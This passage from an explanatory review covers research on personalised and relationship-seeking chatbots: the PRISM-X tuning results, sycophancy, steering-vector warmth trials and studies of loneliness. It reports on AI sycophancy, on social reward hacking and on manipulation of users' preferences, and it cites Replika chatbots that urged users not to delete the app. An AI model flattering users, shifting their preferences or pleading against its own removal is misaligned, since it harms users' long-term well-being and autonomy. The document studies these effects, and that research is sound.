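| Model | First choice after opening answer | Rating compared with generic (0–100 scale) | Weekly price compared with generic |
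|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised tuning | 31.8% | +5.78 | +$0.43 |
| Pooled tuning | 28.5% | +4.33 | +$0.33 |
| Generic | 22.0% | – | – |
| Prompted | 17.7% | −3.61 | −$0.22 |

Participants clearly preferred both tuned models to the generic one, but the advantage of personalised over pooled tuning was much smaller. They rated the personalised model 1.46 points higher than the pooled model, a statistically significant difference. The gap in first choices narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple tests, and the final rankings showed no reliable difference. Pooled tuning, which does not adapt the model to the individual user, produced about three-quarters of the personalised model's rating gain over the generic model.

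Kirk and colleagues suggest that the pooled model may already be partly personalised. If people who ask a certain kind of question tend to like a certain kind of answer, a model can infer that preference from the question alone. Alternatively, most people may want similar things from a chatbot, which would fit Eldagla and colleagues' findings. The experiment can't rule out larger gains from more data, since participants had averaged only about five conversations each in PRISM.

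The poor result for prompting is weak evidence about how well commercial chatbots personalise, which they mostly do by adding information about the user to the prompt. The authors caution that they used small open models, with 8 or 70 billion parameters, and did not optimise the prompts. They expect prompting to work better with frontier models.

### Simulated users

Because human experiments are slow and expensive, many researchers test personalisation on language models simulating users. Kirk and colleagues checked this approach by having GPT-4o imitate each participant from their PRISM profile. The simulated users nearly reproduced the overall ranking of the four models but predicted individual preferences poorly. Even when GPT-4o could read a participant's actual conversations, it identified their favourite model only 40.1% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Participants' own ratings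 and rankings agreed on a favourite 68.8% of the time. When the simulated users held their own conversations, accuracy fell to 32.3%, and they ranked the first model in the list best about six times as often as the last. They also tended to avoid subjects that real people raised, such as abortion and the Israel–Palestine conflict. Newer simulation methods may do better, but a personalisation method that performs well with simulated users like these could still fail to suit real individuals.

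### Active and passive methods

The 2023 paper predicted that passive methods would bring more profiling, and participants in PRISM-X rated how acceptable they found each approach. On a 100-point scale that combined usefulness, control and comfort, active methods averaged 74.2 and passive methods 52.5. Among the active methods, written instructions scored about 76 and ratings of answers about 73. Among the passive methods, chat history scored 64, demographics 61, psychological traits 50, and a hypothetical system that watches the user's face and eyes through a camera 36. Without the camera system, the passive average would be about 58, still about 16 points below the active average.

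These answers support the Oxford group's preference for active methods, but the participants were earning £12 an hour to rate model responses and had already chosen to do such work twice. People who use a chatbot for free might be less willing to spend time teaching it, even if they dislike the alternative.

### Length, sycophancy and relationship-seeking

Some of the tuned models' success came from writing longer answers. Their opening answers averaged 355 characters, against 306 for the generic model and 262 for the prompted one, and each extra 100 characters multiplied the odds that people would choose an answer by 1.57. After adjusting for length, Kirk and colleagues found that the prompted model was no longer significantly less likely to be chosen than the generic one. The pooled model's advantage shrank sharply, while the personalised model kept a significant lead over the generic model.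 This supports personalisation, though only in comparison with the generic model, not with pooled tuning.

Tuning also changed how the models treated people. On 10-point scales graded by GPT-5.4, the two tuned models scored higher than the others on sycophancy (by 0.50 points), specificity (0.46) and relationship-seeking (0.63), which means presenting the AI as a social peer and building emotional connection. Participants gave higher ratings to conversations with more of any of these traits, even after the researchers adjusted for length. One extra point of specificity was associated with 4.88 more rating points, compared with 2.25 for sycophancy and 1.11 for relationship-seeking. On these figures, greater specificity contributed roughly twice as much to the tuned models' ratings as greater sycophancy.

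The increase appeared in models trained on feedback from people in dozens of countries, so recruiting a more diverse panel did not prevent it. Because the analysis grouped the two tuned models together, it doesn't show whether personalisation made the problem worse than pooled tuning did. Within conversations, when the model flattered or agreed more, the user tended to do the same in the next message, and the model then tended to respond in kind. Participants judged the models within a session of about an hour, which was too short to show whether the warmth they rewarded would be good for them over weeks of use. The group tested that in separate trials.

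## Socioaffective alignment and the trials of AI companionship, 2025

The Oxford group already had a reason to distrust ratings from a single session, such as those in PRISM-X. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, which first appeared in February 2025, had argued that months with an AI system can change what a person wants and how they judge the system, which makes their ratings a poor guide to what is good for them. Kirk wrote the paper with colleagues including Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, and Christopher Summerfield, a psychologist at Oxford. Kirk, Summerfield, Vidgen and Hale then tested parts of the argument in month-long trials.

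### How a relationship moves the target

The argument starts from psychology that long predates language models. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum built ELIZA, a chatbot that imitated a psychotherapist by following simple rules. His secretary had watched him work on it for months, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. Later research suggests that people respond socially to a technology on two conditions: it must give social cues, such as greetings or jokes, and it must seem like the source of a message rather than a channel for someone else's. A chatbot meets both conditions, but a phone fails the second, however many hours a day its owner spends on it.

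Kirk and colleagues used three features from social psychology to distinguish a relationship from a single interaction: each side's behaviour affects the other, neither side is replaceable, and past exchanges shape later ones. Most chatbots of the time lacked all three because they began each conversation afresh. The researchers expected personalisation to change this. A system that remembers its user provides continuity, and the more it learns, the harder it becomes to replace. An agent that also handles someone's bookings and email gives them practical reasons to depend on it. The user's belief that there is a relationship is enough to affect them, even if the system feels nothing.

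Preference tuning assumes that what a user wants is fixed and that her ratings measure how well each answer meets it. In a relationship with a chatbot, both her wants and the way she rates answers can change. Someone who once asked for blunt criticism of her short stories may, after months of friendly conversation, come to want praise. She may also rate a mediocre answer highly because she has grown fond of the chatbot that wrote it. In the paper's terms, the relationship changes both the reward function (what she wants) and the reward signal (how she judges what she gets), so alignment has no fixed target. Socioaffective alignment means aligning AI with human goals while accounting for how the AI and its user change each other over time.

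The evidence for this last step was thin, consisting of anecdotes, such as a blogger's account of falling in love with a chatbot, and studies of how people take advice from friends. The authors acknowledged that most people had no close relationship with an AI system, and that most experiments on how people respond to computers had lasted a single session.

### Social reward hacking

In AI safety, reward hacking means earning reward in a way the designers did not intend. For example, a cleaning robot might knock over vases so that it has more mess to clean up. In social reward hacking, an AI uses social cues to win short-term rewards, such as high ratings or longer chats, in ways that harm the user's long-term well-being.

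Kirk and colleagues mention chatbots on the companion service Replika that urged users not to delete the app. If a company trains a companion to prolong conversations, such a plea earns reward because some people who had decided to leave will stay. Training can therefore reinforce the plea once a chatbot happens to produce it, even if nobody designed it. But a company could also write one deliberately, and Kirk and colleagues don't show which happened at Replika. The definition is also hard to apply because it depends on whether staying is bad for the user in the long run, which can't be determined from a transcript of the conversation.

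### Three dilemmas within one person

The paper based its account of long-term well-being on Basic Psychological Needs Theory, which holds that people need competence, autonomy and relatedness. It paired each need with a dilemma.

Someone who complains to a chatbot about his job every evening may want sympathy now, but he might be better off next year if the chatbot helped him prepare for a difficult talk with his manager. This conflict between his present and future selves bears on competence, the experience of mastering something. If he resigns a few months later, he may be unable to tell how far the decision was his own, because people take advice more readily from those they feel close to. The boundary between self and system is then in doubt, and so is his autonomy. If he finds the chatbot more patient than his friends and calls them less often, it may meet some of his need to belong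 and feel connected, known as relatedness, while weakening the friendships that met the rest.

The 2023 tiers offer little help with these dilemmas. They restrict requests that break the law or a provider's rules, and nobody in this story has broken either. The authors mostly leave the dilemmas as open questions. One of their few concrete suggestions is to add deliberate friction, so that people don't lose skills by handing every task to an AI.

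### Whether preferences are the right target

The paper joined a dispute over whether AI should aim to satisfy preferences at all. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues argued that it should not. They held that people construct preferences from their values and reasons, so a preference is only evidence of what matters to someone. They added that raters in preference tuning rarely report what they personally want and instead judge what makes a good assistant, for example by rating how well a response follows an instruction. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would make being a good assistant the explicit target. In their view, a good assistant admits uncertainty about what the user wants, doesn't pretend to know the answer to a hard choice, lets the user's values change without manipulating them, and respects other people. It still has to learn each user's preferences,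 but society should negotiate the standards for how it uses them.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, worked out what goes wrong when a system can influence the preferences it is trying to satisfy. Let $a_t$ be the system's action at step $t$ and $\theta_t$ the person's state of mind at that step. Leaving out the rest of the situation, write $R_{\theta_t}(a_t)$ for the score the person gives the action in that state of mind. A system that tries to please the person at every moment maximises

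$$R_{\theta_0}(a_0) + R_{\theta_1}(a_1) + \cdots + R_{\theta_{H-1}}(a_{H-1})$$

over $H$ steps. The subscript on $R$ causes the trouble, because the system's actions affect $\theta_t$. In their example, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories. Showing him one costs 100 points by his current standards, but it turns him into a believer who values each further one at 100. Over three steps the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so the system does better by converting him than by leaving him alone.

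An obvious fix, judging every step by Bob's original preferences, $\theta_0$, would have the system keep him a believer if he was one when it learned his preferences, even if he begins to have doubts. Carroll and colleagues compared eight definitions of alignment and found that each either permits objectionable influence or is too cautious to be useful. One of the most cautious allows an action plan only if all of Bob's possible selves prefer it to doing nothing, which in his case leaves only doing nothing. It is also impossible to identify the "real" Bob from the mathematics, because the same numbers can fit a different story in which the influence looks desirable.

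Kirk, Gabriel and their co-authors drew on both papers. They added the claim that people are easier to influence when they feel they are in a relationship, and they proposed the three psychological needs as a standard that doesn't depend on what the user currently prefers. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) suggests why they needed a standard from outside those preferences. According to the paper, every attempt to repair preferences, for example by discounting choices made under addiction, has to borrow ideas about what is good from somewhere other than the preferences themselves.

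Applying a borrowed standard can be criticised as paternalistic. Someone may know all the facts and still prefer a chatbot's company to other people's, and it isn't clear who should overrule them, if anyone. The 2025 paper partly answers this objection by proposing that an AI should push for change only if the user seeks it, and that designers should help people notice patterns they would reject on reflection. But reflection may come too late. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, an assistant trained to maximise Alice's satisfaction soothes her worries about her health until she is happy to eat badly and sincerely endorses what it did.

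Muldoon and Parke (2025) focus on companies, and say in the subtitle of *Cruel companionship* that AI companions "exploit loneliness and commodify intimacy". Kirk and her co-authors also mention profit and compare companion services to social media platforms competing for attention, but they focus on the individual user and leave markets and institutions mainly to other research. A company that profits from attachment could accept their analysis and still have no reason to act on it.

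### A dial for warmth

The February paper called for studies of real people over time. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reported such a study that December, and the paper was later revised. Its trials ran from April to June.

The researchers needed to vary how strongly a model sought a relationship while changing as little else as possible. They used a steering vector, a direction added to the model's internal activations. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which represents the text as long lists of numbers. At layer 31 of Llama 3.1 70B, the researchers changed the activations $h$ to

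$$h' = h + \lambda v$$

The researchers trained $v$ on about 16,000 pairs of answers. In each pair, one answer sought a relationship, for example by joking, expressing emotion or claiming life experience, and the other was formal and detached. The training aimed to make the first kind more likely when $v$ was added and the second kind more likely when it was subtracted. The multiplier $\lambda$ controls how strongly $v$ is added or subtracted, and they set it to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1.

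Steering was more complicated than writing an instruction to be warm, but harder for users to override. When simulated users asked the model to act more like a close friend or more like a tool, prompted models shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, while steered models shifted by less than a quarter of a point. However, sycophancy also rose steadily with $\lambda$, from 37% on the researchers' tests at $\lambda = -1.5$ to 89% at $\lambda = 1.5$, a slightly wider range of $\lambda$ than the trials used. The trials therefore can't fully separate the effects of warmth from those of agreement.

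In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults, roughly matching the census, signed up to talk to one version of the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned which version each person used, whether they discussed their emotional lives or UK politics, and whether the model could remember earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later.

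### Liking it less and missing it more

The main comparisons are between the two relationship-seeking versions of the chatbot (positive $\lambda$) and the two relationship-avoiding versions (negative $\lambda$), so they don't measure how using a relationship-seeking chatbot differs from using no chatbot.

| Outcome | Relationship-seeking minus relationship-avoiding |
|---|---|
| How engaging, first session | about +11 points out of 100 |
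| How engaging, twentieth session | about +4 points |
| How helpful, whole month | +0.22 points (not significant) |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.04 points |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.83 points |
| Seeing the AI as a friend more than a tool | +14.48 points |
| Emotional health | 0.00 standard deviations (not significant) |
| Social health | +0.04 standard deviations (not significant) |

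The warm versions' advantage in engagement shrank as people tired of them and grew to like the cold ones. Ratings from the first session alone would have overestimated the lasting appeal of warmth by nearly three times. This matters for preference tuning, which relies on such ratings and made models more relationship-seeking in PRISM-X.

Meanwhile, sadness at the end of each week's conversations, which Kirk and colleagues call separation distress, rose over the month, and rose faster with the warm versions. They interpret the combination as "wanting" without "liking", a pattern familiar from addiction research. Participants also felt less understood as the weeks passed, which one would not expect in a deepening friendship. Most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, though, when participants knew they were about to lose access to the model. Some of it may be ordinary regret at the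 end of a study that 93% of them said they had enjoyed.

The researchers also tested for attachment in behaviour by telling participants at the end that the servers would shut down, then letting them either say goodbye to the AI or finish at once. Saying goodbye took time and earned no extra pay, yet 44% did it. The rate was highest for a moderately warm model but also raised for the coldest one, so warm and cold versions did not differ on average. Of those who said goodbye to the coldest version, 16% felt worse about it afterwards.

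Engagement, attachment and the wish for future companionship all peaked at a moderate warmth setting of 0.5, while the warmest version put some people off. When the researchers scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, the median model from 2025 matched a setting of about 0.28, and warmth was trending upwards. A company that adjusted warmth to maximise ratings would therefore end up near the setting that produced the most attachment.

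Warmth had no measurable effect on emotional or social health. For emotional health, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, so any average effect over the month was very small. People felt slightly better straight after talking to a warm version, but this faded. The topic of conversation mattered a little more. People who discussed their emotional lives ended the month with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations lower than those who discussed politics. They were no worse off than people who had a single session, while the politics group was better off. The comparison with single-session participants is weaker than the others because the researchers did not assign people at random to the one-session and four-week studies.

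These results support only half of the idea of social reward hacking. Social cues raised ratings more at first than they did later. But the definition also requires harm to long-term well-being, and on average the trial found no such harm from warmth.

### What "23 people" means

An average can hide people who fare badly, so Kirk and colleagues sorted participants by how their answers changed over the month. In 23% of them, liking fell while separation distress rose, which they treat as a sign of dependency. They estimated that one more person would show this pattern for every 23 given a warm version instead of a cold one, a figure epidemiologists call the number needed to harm.

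The estimate comes from an odds ratio of 1.28. To see how the two figures fit together, suppose that 21% of people with a cold version show the pattern (a rate chosen here for illustration). Their odds are 0.21 to 0.79. Multiplying by 1.28 and converting back to a probability gives

$$\frac{0.21}{0.79} \times 1.28 \approx 0.340, \qquad \frac{0.340}{1 + 0.340} \approx 25.4\%$$

The difference is 4.4 percentage points, which gives a number needed to harm of about 23. The number was 11 for people who had emotional conversations with a warm version, compared with those who discussed politics with a cold version.

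"Harm" is a strong word for what the researchers counted. They classified people by the direction of each trend, so someone who liked the model slightly less and missed it slightly more counts as showing the pattern. This classification is not a diagnosis of addiction. The evidence for the figure of 23 is also modest, with a p-value of 0.025 on a one-sided test.

### Memory made little difference

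The 2025 argument gave personalisation a central role, holding that a system that remembers its user should feel more like a partner in a relationship. In the trial, half the participants had a model that received summaries of their earlier conversations and an instruction to use them. When asked whether the AI seemed to remember previous conversations, they gave an average rating of 83.6 out of 100, compared with 33.0 among participants whose model had no memory. Yet memory did not make the model more likeable, engaging or helpful, and it had no effect on emotional or social health. It made people see the AI as slightly more of a friend (+2.98 points) and AI in general as seeming more conscious (+4.53), but changing the model's warmth had much larger effects on both.

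Kirk and colleagues suggest that a warm manner creates an illusion of personalisation. Even when the model had no memory, people rated a warm version 13.2 points higher than a cold one on how well it remembered them. This illusion may be part of the explanation, but it is much smaller than the 50-point difference that real memory made. If feeling remembered built attachment, memory should have produced a good deal of it.

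A simpler reading is that, over four weeks, how a chatbot talks matters more than what information it has about the user. This weakens the 2025 argument's step from personalisation to relationships, but not its claim about social cues. It also bears on the group's 2023 worry that personalised models would encourage anthropomorphism and dependence, since an unpersonalised model with a warm manner can have much the same effect.

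The trial tested a narrow kind of personalisation, however. The model could recall facts, but it did not learn from the user's ratings as the personalised model in PRISM-X did, and it did not carry out tasks for users. The conversations were short, and participants picked from set lists of topics. Memory might matter more to someone who has confided for a year in a companion they chose. All the participants were in the UK and talked to versions of one open model, so results could also differ for other populations or more capable systems.

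### Loneliness outside the trials

Other research suggests that AI companions can briefly relieve loneliness. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites experiments in which talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness more than watching YouTube did and about as much as talking to a stranger. It also cites a study in which daily texting with a companion reduced loneliness less than daily texting with a randomly assigned person, although the human pairs had met briefly beforehand.

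The longer-term evidence is less favourable. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, and 439 of them again about a year later. Those who used chatbots more intensively at the second survey spent less time with other people in person, and those who spent less time with people reported lower well-being. The associations were small, and the researchers measured all three at the same follow-up, so they can't establish which came first. Unhappy people may see less of their friends and turn to chatbots as a result. Because 63% of the original participants didn't take the second survey, those who did may also be unrepresentative, despite a statistical correction.

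An experiment on ordinary ChatGPT use provides stronger causal evidence. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular users in the United States to give up AI assistants, randomly assigning them to stop for two weeks or one day. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, and the gap was 0.16 two weeks after the break ended. The two-week group also saw more people in person. As in the Oxford trial, broader well-being did not change. Participants knew which group they were in, which could have affected their answers, and more people dropped out of the one-day group (26%) than the two-week group (14%).

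Few of these people were looking for companionship, since 84% said they used ChatGPT mostly for productivity. If the result holds up, people can become lonelier from using an assistant even when they aren't seeking a relationship with it, simply because they no longer need to ask anyone else. About 8% of those who gave up AI for two weeks described asking friends, family or colleagues questions they would otherwise have asked a chatbot. The Oxford trial's randomised comparison could not have detected this effect, because the cold versions of its chatbot answered questions too.
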